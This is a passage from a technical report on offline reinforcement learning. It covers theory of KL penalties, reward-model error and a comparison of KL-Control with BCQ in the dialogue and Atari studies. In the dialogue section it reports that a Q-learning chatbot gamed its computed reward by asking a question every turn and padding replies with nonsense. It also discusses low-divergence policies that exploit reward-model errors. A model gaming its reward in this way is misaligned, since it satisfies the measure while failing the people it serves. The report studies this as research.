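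Determinism matters because a single record of a deterministic transition is enough to determine its reward and next state. Suppose an action yields a reward of 100 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, and the dataset contains it once, with the reward of 100. The learned value is then 100, although the true value is 1, and the constraint still allows the action because it appears in the dataset. Games with sticky actions also have random outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

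Neural networks fall outside the theorem for two further reasons. Unlike changing one entry in a table, updating a network's value for one action also changes its values for others, which made the values diverge in the spillover example. And in a robot task almost no state occurs twice, so a strict rule that permits only the actions recorded in each state would leave one action in almost every state. The deep versions of BCQ therefore rely on a learned model of likely actions and have settings to tune, which the tabular constraint does not.

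### How much data a KL penalty needs

Theorems about KL penalties usually concern sample complexity, the number of records a learner needs to come within some gap $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. An upper bound gives a number of records that is enough for a particular algorithm, and a lower bound gives the minimum that any algorithm needs on some problems.

The simplest setting is the contextual bandit, where the agent sees a state, takes one action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and stops. Nothing bootstraps. The learner maximises

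$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

and the gap is $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ is the closed-form optimum from the previous section. By the rearrangement given there, this gap equals $c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If every reward estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, the divergence is at most $\delta^2/2c^2$, so the gap is at most $\delta^2/2c$. Averages of $n$ noisy rewards have errors of around $1/\sqrt{n}$, and squaring them gives a gap of around $1/n$. Without a penalty, the loss can be as large as the error itself, and the number of records grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

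The estimates also have to be good for the right actions, which is where coverage comes in. The usual measure is the single-policy concentrability coefficient,

$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}$$

All-policy concentrability is the same ratio with the worst possible policy in place of $\pi^*$. In the three-action state, the all-policy coefficient is 100, because one possible policy always takes the action that appears in 1% of the data. If the estimates there were correct, $C^*$ would be 91 at $c = 1$, 24 at $c = 2$ and 4 at $c = 5$. A stronger penalty reduces the coverage needed because it moves the target policy toward the data.

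Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, were the first to reach the $1/\varepsilon$ rate with single-policy coverage. Earlier work either required all-policy coverage or reached only $1/\varepsilon^2$. Zhao et al. also proved that the dependence on $C^*$ is unavoidable. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the fast rate to forward KL.

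Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, then settled the tabular case almost completely. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the best achievable gap after $n$ records is

$$\frac{SAC^*}{c\,n}\ \text{ if } c \text{ is above } \sqrt{SAC^*/n}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}\ \text{ if it is below.}$$

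When $SAC^* = 100$, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 100,000 records at $c = 0.1$ and about a million with a very weak penalty. Halving the gap doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

Besides the KL penalty, the algorithm behind this bound uses pessimism. Before forming the policy, it lowers each action's average reward by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of records of that action in that state. If no reward exceeds 1, then with 20 state-action pairs and 95% confidence, the deduction is about 0.05 for 10,000 records and above 5 for a single record. The deduction accounts for the record counts, which the KL divergence ignores. KL-Control takes a minimum over dropout masks for a similar purpose, but none of these proofs covers that step.

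### Many steps and several players

Three papers go beyond single decisions or single agents. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) covers episodes of $H$ steps. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) covers discounted problems, where the effective horizon is $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) covers two-player zero-sum games in which each player's objective includes a KL penalty. The table gives their results in this report's notation, again without constants and logarithms.

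| Setting | Records needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ | What the data must cover | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision (Ji and colleagues) | $SAC^*/(c\varepsilon)$, or $SAC^*/\varepsilon^2$ for weak penalties | the regularised optimum | the exact rate beyond tables |
| Q-learning over $H$ steps (Hao and colleagues) | $H^7SAC^*/(c\varepsilon)$ with pessimism | the states and actions that the regularised optimum visits | whether fewer records would do |
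| Discounted (Liu) | $H^3SAC^*/(c\varepsilon)$ for $c \ge 1.4H$ | the same | the same rate at smaller $c$ without a minimum number of records per action |
| Zero-sum game (Zhang and colleagues) | $(1/c + 1/c^3)\,C_{\mathrm{uni}}\ln N/\varepsilon$ | the equilibrium, and every departure from it by one player | other kinds of game |

In the last row, $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ measures coverage and $N$ is the number of payoff functions that the learner considers.

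The Q-learning result is the closest to KL-Control. Its update uses the same soft value, but it stores Q-values in a table. Every entry starts at zero, the lowest possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and entries for actions missing from the data stay at zero. The table therefore cannot give *right* an arbitrary value of 5.

Hao and colleagues prove the $1/\varepsilon$ rate with and without pessimism. Without it, their bound is larger by a factor of $H e^{H(H+1)/c}$. For ten steps at $c = 1$, the exponential factor is about $10^{48}$. Raising $c$ to 100 reduces it to about 3, but then no action's probability can exceed its prior probability by more than about 10%. They point out that a strong enough penalty makes the problem trivial, because the prior is already close to the regularised optimum.

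For discounted problems, Liu proves matching upper and lower bounds when the regularisation strength $c$ is at least $1.4H$. In that range, the optimal policy gives no action more than 2.04 times its prior probability in any state. When $c$ is smaller, the proved upper bound has $H^4$ instead of $H^3$, unless the data contain enough records of each relevant action.

Random transitions also complicate coverage when the prior collects the data. Small changes in the action probabilities compound along an episode, and the ratio between the optimum's and the prior's chances of reaching a state can grow without limit. Liu shows that an event's probability under the prior is still bounded below by a power law in its probability under the optimum. At $c = 6H$, any event that occurs in 1% of episodes under the optimum occurs in at least about 0.006% of episodes under the prior.

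Liu also constructs a problem in which a learner needs pessimism even with the KL penalty. One action has prior probability one half and succeeds with probability three quarters. The other half of the prior probability is spread over so many rare actions that each appears about once in the data, and each succeeds with probability one half. Many rare actions are therefore observed once and succeed that one time. When $c$ is small relative to $H$, a learner that uses the observed averages without correcting for uncertainty puts at least half its probability on these actions. A pessimistic learner avoids this mistake, but the KL penalty does little to prevent it because the rare actions together are common under the prior.

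At large $c$, Liu says it is unknown whether pessimism is needed. In a simulation at $c = 8H$, the learner without pessimism lost less than either of two pessimistic versions, but Liu designed that problem to compare the two versions, not to test whether pessimism is needed. In the game setting, Zhang and colleagues' method works without pessimism. It fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the fitted game, and the zero-sum structure cancels the errors that would arise from both players departing from equilibrium at once. But the guarantee requires the broader coverage condition and includes the $1/c^3$ term, which is already 1,000 at $c = 0.1$. Hao and colleagues list later work that extends fast rates to games that are not zero-sum.

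### The target is not the raw reward

All these KL results measure the gap to the regularised optimum, which may itself earn little reward. Suppose a learner knows the true rewards in the three-action state: 1 for the common action, 2 for the uncommon one and 0 for the rare one. At $c = 2$ the regularised optimum earns 1.13 on average. A learner that reaches this optimum has a gap of zero, although always taking the uncommon action would earn 2.

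The definition of $J$ also implies that the learned policy's raw reward is at most $\varepsilon + c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$ below that of any other policy $\pi$. For this gap to be of order $\varepsilon$, $c$ must shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which turns $1/(c\varepsilon)$ into $1/\varepsilon^2$. The fast rate is therefore lost when the goal is raw reward, which is consistent with the known lower bound for unregularised learning that Zhao and colleagues cite.

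The theorems also assume that $c$ and the prior are given. Changing $c$ changes the target, so a smaller gap at one strength than at another doesn't mean a better score in the game. In the bandit papers, the prior is exactly the policy that produced the data, whereas the Atari version of KL-Control has to estimate that policy by cloning. Hao and colleagues allow the prior to differ from the behaviour policy, but the behaviour policy must then cover every action that the prior allows in the states the optimum visits, which is a strong requirement when the prior is a language model.

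The bounds apply to the output of a table or an exact calculation, without gradient steps or a target network, so we cannot use them to predict whether a network will improve and then collapse during training. They are also too loose to be useful in practice. At the sample sizes Liu simulates, the proved bounds exceed the loss from simply returning the prior.

### What a KL budget does not bound

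Limiting the KL divergence limits how far probabilities move. It puts no limit on how much the estimated value can rise as a result. Suppose a policy raises one action's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 and scales the others down in proportion. The divergence is

$$0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.001} + 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.999} \approx 0.37$$

in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. If the network overestimates that action by 100, the error adds about 10 to the policy's estimated value. With an overestimate of 1,000 it adds about 100, and the divergence is still 0.37. A penalty instead of a budget helps only if it is strong enough. With an overestimate of 100 and otherwise equal values, the move looks worthwhile at any $c$ below about 27. Reward clipping limits the true values but not the network's estimates.

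Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a theorem about this weakness in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They study language models trained on a learned reward, so the error is in the reward rather than in bootstrapped values, but the same mathematics applies. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, there are always policies with arbitrarily high estimated reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the base model. If the true utility is light-tailed, these policies do no better on it than the base model.

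The construction gives a small probability to very large errors. Each policy in the table below makes choices with errors above $t$ just often enough to raise its average estimate by at least 10. Under the prior, the probability of an error above $t$ is either $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-t}$ (not heavy-tailed).

| $t$ | How often the policy picks an error above $t$ | KL if the tail is $1/t^3$ | KL if the tail is $e^{-t}$ |
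|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to produce the same false gain shrinks as the errors get larger and rarer, whereas with a light tail it never falls much below 10 nats.

The paper also gives a result that favours KL penalties. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true utility of the best policy grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for nonsense sequences that score highly, but found none that a policy could exploit while keeping KL divergence low. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and only about 0.02 to the reward. However, they doubt that the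 errors are independent of utility in practice, and their theorem on heavy-tailed errors shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist, not that training finds them.

### Chi-squared penalties and the case for KL

The chi-squared divergence responds to the ratio of the two probabilities, where KL responds to its logarithm:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a p(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)} - 1\right)^2$$

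Raising an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 gives a chi-squared divergence of 4.9 and a KL divergence of 0.37. If the probability started at 0.00001 instead, the chi-squared divergence would rise to 500, while the KL divergence would roughly double to 0.83.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this is the right quantity to penalise, because it measures how well accuracy on the data carries over to a new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under $\pi$ is at most

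$$\sqrt{\left(1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,p)\right)\times \text{mean squared error under } p}$$

In the example with one overestimate of 100 and no other errors, the mean squared error under the prior is 10 and the bound is 10.4. The actual average error is 10, so the chi-squared divergence accounts for nearly all of the error that the KL budget does not capture.

It also changes how the result depends on the strength. The table gives the true average reward in the three-action state when the learner estimates that the rare action is worth 8. The prior's average reward is 1.08.

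| Strength $c$ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

The chi-squared penalty is much less sensitive to a poor choice of $c$. The resulting policy still earns far less than the 2 that the uncommon action would earn, because a penalty based on probabilities alone cannot distinguish a good rare action from an overestimated one.

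Huang and colleagues prove that their method's raw reward comes close to that of any policy the data cover well, with a gap that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also give an example where a standard KL-based method for language models has no good regularisation strength, because the policy always either exploits errors or stays too close to the prior, while their own method does well when tuned. The best strength for their method depends on quantities the learner doesn't know, and they say it is unclear how to choose it from the data. A default proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ works, with a somewhat worse guarantee.

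The chi-squared method still keeps a KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can cut an action's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the formula the method uses to train the policy directly. Any positive amount of KL prevents this. KL is also easy to estimate from samples, and its curvature produces the fast rates. Zhao and colleagues note that it is the only divergence that belongs to both of the standard families with these two properties.

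They also prove that a KL penalty with pessimistic reward estimates needs only single-policy coverage, which suggests keeping the KL penalty and correcting the reward estimates instead. This correction is difficult with neural networks. In a table, the number of records determines how much to deduct from an estimate. A neural network has no such count for a state absent from the data, so the deduction has to be based on a substitute such as dropout.

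## Comparisons at one fixed setting in dialogue and Atari

Two 2019 studies compared KL-control with discrete forms of BCQ on fixed data and reached opposite rankings. Jaques and colleagues found that KL-control trained better chatbots than plain Q-learning or a discrete form of BCQ. A few months later, Fujimoto and colleagues tested KL-control on Atari against a different discrete form of BCQ, which won in all nine games. Both teams set the regularisation strength at $c = 2$, and neither reported results at any other strength.

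### The dialogue trial

The dialogue data consisted of 14,232 messages from users, each paired with a bot's reply. Jaques and colleagues had trained the bots on film dialogue and Reddit threads and put them on a public website. Users could vote replies up or down but rarely did, so the researchers computed a reward from the text of the conversations. It combined seven measures with roughly equal weights. Six depended at least partly on the user:

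- positive sentiment
- a shift from negative to positive sentiment
- laughter, counted as occurrences of "ha"
- the number of words typed
- the length of the conversation
- how close the reply was in meaning to the user's message

The seventh was whether the bot asked a question, which a bot can do whenever it likes.

After the new bots were trained, 90 paid raters talked to them for at least three turns each and gave 718 ratings. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales, so the highest possible total is 35. The table gives the average totals from this trial and from a second one by the same group, published in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020).

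| Model | Total, 2019 trial | Total, 2020 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning and a prior averaged over several models | 14.44 | not tested |
| KL-control with ordinary Q-learning | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Q-learning with the pessimistic dropout target | 11.07 | 9.38 |
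| Discrete BCQ | 10.58 | 10.17 |

The three KL-control models together did significantly better than the other three reinforcement learning models in 2019 (p < 0.05). The order within each group is much less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals extend 1.5 to 2 points either way. In the second trial, the two KL-control variants swapped places, and discrete BCQ rose from last place to ahead of both forms of Q-learning. The 2019 total for Q-learning also seems to be wrong, because its five component scores add up to 10.92, not 11.91. If the components are right, KL-control's lead over Q-learning was about a point larger than the table shows.

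Without the penalty, the models moved steadily further from the language model during training. The Q-learning bot learned to earn reward by asking a question on every turn and filling each reply to the 30-word limit with nonsensical phrases like "where did you say to me?". The KL-control bots kept to plausible English and became more cheerful and polite, presumably because users had responded well to that in the recorded conversations.

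None of the trained bots matched the rated quality of the language model they started from. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues mentioned this only in a footnote, where they reported that the bots scored higher than the language model on the reward. The 2020 paper gives the language model's rating as 18.59, almost four points above the best KL-control model. The second trial had more data (45,179 pairs after filtering), 80 raters and longer conversations, and the gap was again almost four points. The confidence intervals do not overlap in either trial.

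Jaques and colleagues blame the small dataset and the reward, which did not cover everything that makes a conversation good. The bots repeated themselves, and in 2020 they fell furthest behind the language model on diversity. When the researchers trained a KL-control bot only to avoid repetition, its total rose to 15.48, close to the untouched model's. The dialogue trials therefore show that a KL penalty limits the damage from offline Q-learning on a poor reward, but not that offline training made a chatbot that people preferred.

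### Nine Atari games

For the Atari comparison, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a DQN agent online for 10 million steps on each game, stopped its learning, and had it record 10 million new transitions. The agent chose random actions 20% of the time in 80% of episodes and 0.1% of the time in the rest, so the data included both exploration and its best play. They used a single agent with fixed behaviour to resemble commercial systems, which usually run one policy for a while and then retrain on the logs.

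Five offline methods trained on these recordings, with three random seeds each:

- DQN
- QR-DQN, which learns the distribution of returns instead of only the average
- REM (random ensemble mixture), which trains random blends of many value estimates
- KL-Control
- the new discrete BCQ, with its threshold at 0.3

The researchers used the same network and learning rate throughout and did minimal tuning. They compared the scores with those of the player that made the recordings, with and without its random actions.

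The three methods without a constraint did badly. The best of them, QR-DQN, generally scored below even the noisy player. BCQ beat every other offline method in every game, but in most games it only matched the noise-free player. Fujimoto and colleagues describe its behaviour as closer to robust imitation than to real improvement.

KL-Control often performed well early in training and then collapsed as its value estimates fell far below any plausible return. In Enduro and Seaquest, the estimates stayed stable and KL-Control performed well to the end. The earlier sections described a different failure, in which errors in the values of unrecorded actions push the estimates up. Fujimoto and colleagues treat both failures as signs of extrapolation error, but KL-Control's target is deliberately pessimistic, which could push values down even without errors on unrecorded actions.

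### Why the ranking reversed

The two studies shared several settings and differed in almost everything else.

| | Dialogue | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Strength $c$ | 2 | 2 |
| Dropout masks | 5 | 5 |
| Discount factor | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Training updates | 800 to 1,000, with early stopping | 10 million |
| Possible actions | 20,000 words | at most 18 |
| Prior | pre-trained language model | clone of the recorded player |
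| KL-Control's choice of action | in proportion to $e^\Psi$ | highest $\Psi$ |
| Discrete BCQ | best of several words drawn from the prior | best action above the threshold |
| Measure of success | human ratings | game score |

In each study, the researchers' own method performed best. Each team knew its own method better, and neither tuned the other's. This doesn't mean that either team weakened the other's method on purpose. The dialogue researchers thanked Scott Fujimoto for approving their discrete version of BCQ, though he and his co-authors later called it naïve.

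The change in BCQ probably matters most. The dialogue version chooses among words drawn from the language model, but the model doesn't constrain the Q-values used to choose among them. Jaques and colleagues attribute the poor ratings to drift in Q-learning, which makes the values for sensible words unrealistic and leads the method to pick odd ones. A reply can contain 30 words, so even an occasional odd choice will spoil many replies. If nonsensical words hold 1% of the prior's probability at each position, and the method draws ten candidates, at least one such word is available about 10% of the time. Over 30 positions, the chance that this happens at least once is about 95%.

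The Atari version of BCQ excludes any action whose estimated probability is less than 0.3 times that of the most likely action. Averaged over episodes, the recorded player took a random action 16% of the time. With 18 actions, its preferred action therefore appears with probability 0.85 and each other action with probability 0.0089, a ratio of about 0.01. If the clone is accurate, BCQ can choose only one action in any state where the player had a clear preference, and that is the action the noise-free player would take. This would explain why BCQ usually matched that player and why its values were stable. It would also mean that BCQ won largely by imitating the player, but the comparison had no behaviour cloning baseline to test this.

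KL-Control could gain less from staying close to its prior in Atari than in dialogue. The dialogue prior was a language model pre-trained on far more text than the 14,232 recorded exchanges, so it could steer the bot towards good English that the recordings didn't contain. The Atari prior was a clone of the recorded player and learned only from what that player did. But BCQ used the same prior as KL-Control in each trial, so the worse prior can explain the reversal only if it hurts KL-Control more than BCQ. That is possible, since KL-Control adds the logarithm of the prior to its values, while BCQ only uses the prior to check whether an action passes the threshold.

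The greedy policy is unlikely to be the cause of KL-Control's problems, since it scored better on Atari than the soft policy. This would be expected, because when all the Q-values are equal, the soft policy copies the noisy player, including its random moves, while the greedy policy always takes the player's preferred action. The greedy policy therefore probably helped KL-Control on average, even if it also made the agent's behaviour change more abruptly once its Q-values became inaccurate.

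The discount factor and the length of training also differ, and both strongly affect how far a biased target can lower the values.

### How far the values can sink

The calculations below are illustrations and come from neither study. They use the Atari settings to see how large the effects could be.

In the Ψ-learning target, each action's value includes the logarithm of its probability under the prior. With 18 actions, this term is $\ln 0.0089$, or about −4.7, for any one exploratory action and about −0.2 for the player's preferred action. KL-Control divides the clipped rewards by $c = 2$, so a single reward adds at most 0.5. An exploratory action therefore overtakes the preferred action only if its return is higher by about nine full rewards.

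| | Preferred action | One exploratory action |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the data | 0.85 | 0.0089 |
| Log-probability | −0.16 | −4.72 |
| Extra return needed to be chosen | none | 9.1 |

This suggests why KL-Control could perform well early in training. Before the network has learned much about future rewards, the log-probabilities dominate the differences between actions, so a greedy agent copies the noise-free player. This effect is only slightly weaker with fewer actions. In a game with four actions, the log-probability of an exploratory action would be −3.2.

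The large negative numbers do not by themselves make the values decline. If there are no rewards and $\Psi(s,a) = \ln p(a|s)$ for every action, the log-sum-exp over actions is $\ln \sum_a p(a|s) = \ln 1 = 0$. The next state's value is then zero, so the update leaves $\Psi$ unchanged. A persistent decline must therefore come from some other source of bias.

The minimum over dropout masks is an obvious candidate. Suppose it lowers the estimated value of the next state by $d$ on every backup. The error $e$ in a state's value then settles where

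$$e = \gamma\,(e - d), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = -\frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma}$$

This is $-99d$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $-d$ at the dialogue trial's discount of 0.5, so the same five masks can lower the values 99 times as much on Atari. If the values from different masks follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. A standard deviation of 0.5 then gives $d = 0.58$, and the values on Atari eventually fall by about 58, which is more than the highest possible return of 50 after dividing by $c$.

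The sinking is slow because the target network in the Atari study refreshed only every 8,000 updates. If the network fits its targets fully between refreshes, the error reaches half its final size after 69 refreshes, or about 550,000 updates into a run of 10 million. The dialogue models trained for at most 1,000 updates.

Instead of settling at a low level, the values can fall without limit if the spread between masks grows with their magnitude. Suppose the values are already negative and the standard deviation between masks is a fixed fraction $k$ of their magnitude. Each backup then multiplies the values by $\gamma(1 + 1.16k)$, which is above 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ once $k$ exceeds about 0.9%. With a spread of 2%, the values double in magnitude roughly every 54 refreshes. At $\gamma = 0.5$, they diverge only if the spread exceeds 86%. A setting that was harmless in dialogue could therefore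 make values diverge on Atari with no change to $c$ or the number of masks.

Lowering every action's value by the same amount would not hurt the agent, because its choices would stay the same. Performance can collapse only if the bias is larger for some actions than for others.

The end of a game makes the bias uneven, because the last transition has no next state to bootstrap from and so carries none of it. An action that leads to the end of the game within ten steps has a bias of about $-9.5d$, while one that keeps the game going for 500 steps has a bias of about $-98d$. With $d = 0.1$ the difference is almost 9, about twice the 4.6-point lead that the prior gives to the preferred action. The agent would then choose to lose quickly, even though its prior strongly favours playing on. Bias can also be uneven because the masks disagree more about rarely seen states than about common ones.

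Fujimoto and colleagues did not test any of this. They show that scores and values fell together, but they did not run KL-Control with a single mask, a lower discount or a different $c$. Establishing the order of cause and effect would require experiments that change one part at a time.

### Nine games at one setting

Fujimoto and colleagues concluded from these results that KL-Control is not robust to its hyperparameters or to varied tasks. The claim about tasks has some support, since at a single setting the method did well in two games and became unstable in the other seven. Three seeds per game is few, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why falling values and falling scores matched so consistently.

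The first half is harder to defend. To measure sensitivity to a hyperparameter, one has to change it and see what happens in the same game. The study used one value of $c$, one number of masks, one dropout rate and one discount factor. At least three different situations would produce the same results:

- Some other setting, perhaps $c = 5$ or a single dropout mask, works in all nine games. The method then needed tuning once.
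- Each game has a good setting, but no setting suits them all. The method then needs tuning for every new task.
- In the seven failing games, no setting is stable for the whole of training. Tuning then can't help, and something in the method has to change.

Only the second case combines sensitivity to hyperparameters with varied tasks. The earlier example of a state in which no KL strength beats the prior shows that the third case is also possible in principle. Fujimoto and colleagues said that more tuning might keep the method stable, which implies that they couldn't tell these cases apart.

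A better argument for their conclusion is that the strength, the number of masks, the dropout rate of 0.2 and the gradient clipping at 1.0 all match the dialogue study, so someone who moved the published settings to a new problem would have got these failures. BCQ didn't show this practical weakness. But the people running the Atari study chose BCQ's threshold with those games in mind, or at least with some knowledge of what the method needs. A fair test of robustness would have moved BCQ to a new domain as well, or given both methods the same number of attempts.

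An appendix to the 2020 dialogue paper suggests that KL-control may need different settings on different problems. Jaques and colleagues tested it on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot), with a discount of 0.99, as on Atari. They replaced the single strength with separate weights, 0.5 on the log-prior and 0.1 on the entropy term. If the reward keeps a weight of one, both weights would be 2 at the dialogue setting, so the log-prior weight was 4 times smaller here and the entropy weight 20 times smaller. On CartPole, over 50 seeds and four kinds of data, KL-control beat Q-learning, behaviour cloning, their discrete version of BCQ and the policy that generated the data.

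A discount of 0.99 therefore doesn't cause failure by itself. But CartPole is far easier than any Atari game, and the paper doesn't say how the group chose those weights or what happens at $c = 2$.

### No later re-run on Atari

No later study appears to have run KL-Control itself on Atari, at $c = 2$ or any other strength, so the 2019 result has been neither replicated nor refuted.

The closest comparison uses a different KL-penalised method. *Batch Reinforcement Learning Through Continuation Method* (Guo, Feng and colleagues, 2021) collected data on eight Atari games in the same way, using a DQN player trained for 10 million steps, with added noise, to record 10 million transitions. Its agent begins with such a strong penalty that it almost clones the player. The penalty then shrinks by 10% at regular intervals. Four critics estimate the values, and when their estimates start to differ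 much more than they did at the end of the cloning phase, the method returns to the last policy from before that point. It beat BCQ, REM and conservative Q-learning (CQL) in seven of the eight games and was about level in the eighth. In several games it also did much better than the noise-free player, which BCQ mostly failed to do.

So a KL penalty can work on this kind of data, but this doesn't settle whether KL-Control can, because Guo and colleagues changed several things at once. Their critic averages the four estimates instead of taking the minimum, which removes the downward push in the illustration above. The penalty's strength changes during training, and a stopping rule protects the agent from a late collapse. They used this rule to choose the checkpoint at which they scored their own agent, but scored the others after a fixed 6 million updates, so any of the other methods that peaked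 early and then declined would have scored below its best.

On simulated robots, the best of several constant strengths did worse than the shrinking one. The policy sometimes got worse again as the strength approached zero, but the stopping rule detected this in time.

Later benchmarks mostly left KL-Control out. *d3rlpy* (Seno and Imai, 2021), a widely used library of offline methods, includes BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC but not KL-Control. *RL Unplugged* (2020), a collection of offline datasets and baselines, reports difficulty scaling BRAC and BCQ to its tasks, but adds that this doesn't mean the algorithms don't work. Implementing someone else's method is often hard enough that a poor score may be due to the implementation. The same caution applies to the one Atari test of KL-Control.

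BCQ's first place has not held up generally either. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned ten methods on 114 datasets, with 100,000 recorded states for each Atari game. No method was best everywhere, and the leaders differed substantially between environments. In the combined scores over 49 of the datasets, IQL was behind BCQ at default settings but ahead of it after tuning, which shows that tuning can change a ranking. KL-Control was not among the ten methods, so the study does not directly show how much tuning would help it.

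### The DQN replay data

*An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2020; first version 2019) had earlier found that methods with no policy constraint could learn Atari games very well offline. DQN, QR-DQN and REM did poorly in the nine-game study because it used different data.

Agarwal and colleagues trained DQN agents online on 60 games and recorded every transition from the first random moves to the end of training, 50 million per run. They then trained new agents on these records and scored them on a scale where a random player gets 0% and the fully trained online DQN gets 100%.

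| Offline method | Median score | Games won against the online DQN, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with the Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

The first two rows differ in the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the network's weights. Changing it took DQN from losing in most games to winning in most, even though the optimiser has nothing to do with how the method handles missing actions. The choice of optimiser can't explain the failures in the nine-game study, because Fujimoto and colleagues also used Adam.

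The amount of data doesn't explain them either. When Agarwal and colleagues kept a random 10% of the recorded episodes, about 5 million transitions, or half as much data as in the nine-game study, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched the online DQN in most of the five games tested. The recordings also didn't have to come from a good player. In another test, they used only the first 20 million frames, again about 5 million transitions, recorded while the online agent was still weak. In most games, the offline agents outperformed the best policy in that data.

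The remaining explanation is the variety of actions in the data. A DQN agent's preferred actions change constantly during training, so over the whole run it tries many different actions in similar situations. The fixed player in the nine-game study had one preferred action in each state and departed from it only at random. An unconstrained method then has little evidence about the alternatives, especially about what happens after several departures in a row. This matches Agarwal and colleagues' explanation, although the two studies also differ in their games and scoring, and neither varied the number of players while holding everything else fixed.

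Varied data also make imitation less useful. Behaviour cloning did poorly on the full replay data because it copies a mix of good and bad players. A KL penalty towards that clone would pull the agent towards weak early play as well as strong late play, so a penalty strength that helps when the data come from one fixed player could be far too high here.

Agarwal and colleagues note that even successful agents start to deteriorate after enough updates, and they used scores from the real game to decide when to stop training. Fujimoto and colleagues plotted the whole course of training, so KL-Control's early peak counts for little in their results, though it would have counted in its favour under Agarwal and colleagues' approach. The two studies' results may therefore differ partly because they measured performance differently.

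With only 1% of the replay data, about 500,000 transitions, the unconstrained methods broke down and their training errors diverged. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the paper that introduced CQL, reports that at this size CQL earned 36 times as much as the best earlier method on Q*bert and 6 times as much on Breakout. Seno and Imai repeated the experiment with ten seeds and added discrete BCQ, at the same threshold of 0.3 as before. These are raw game scores for the best policy in each run:

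| Game | QR-DQN | Discrete BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −16.6 | 13.8 | 16.3 |
| Breakout | 9.0 | 40.7 | 89.8 |
| Q*bert | 696 | 8,059 | 15,792 |
| Seaquest | 603 | 1,005 | 821 |
| Asterix | 551 | 857 | 1,637 |

BCQ beat QR-DQN in all five games, so a constraint can also help with varied data if the dataset is small enough. CQL, which penalises values instead of restricting actions, beat BCQ in four of them.

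The repeat also shows how much a result can depend on who runs the experiment. Seno and Imai copied the published hyperparameters for CQL but scored 1,637 on Asterix, 2.8 times the original 592. Their QR-DQN score was 3.3 times the original. KL-Control's Atari results all come from one team's implementation at one setting.

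## Experiments on why training improves and then collapses

Final scores can't show which part of a method failed first. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) examined the training runs of a KL-penalised method on D4RL's simulated robots, where scores also rose early and then collapsed. They trained it in three ways that differ in how often the agent re-estimates its values.

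All three start by cloning the behaviour policy and learning its Q-function. This Q-function is relatively safe to learn because its targets use only the next actions recorded in the dataset. The policy then maximises BRAC's actor objective, with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)$ as the distance and $\alpha$ as the penalty strength.

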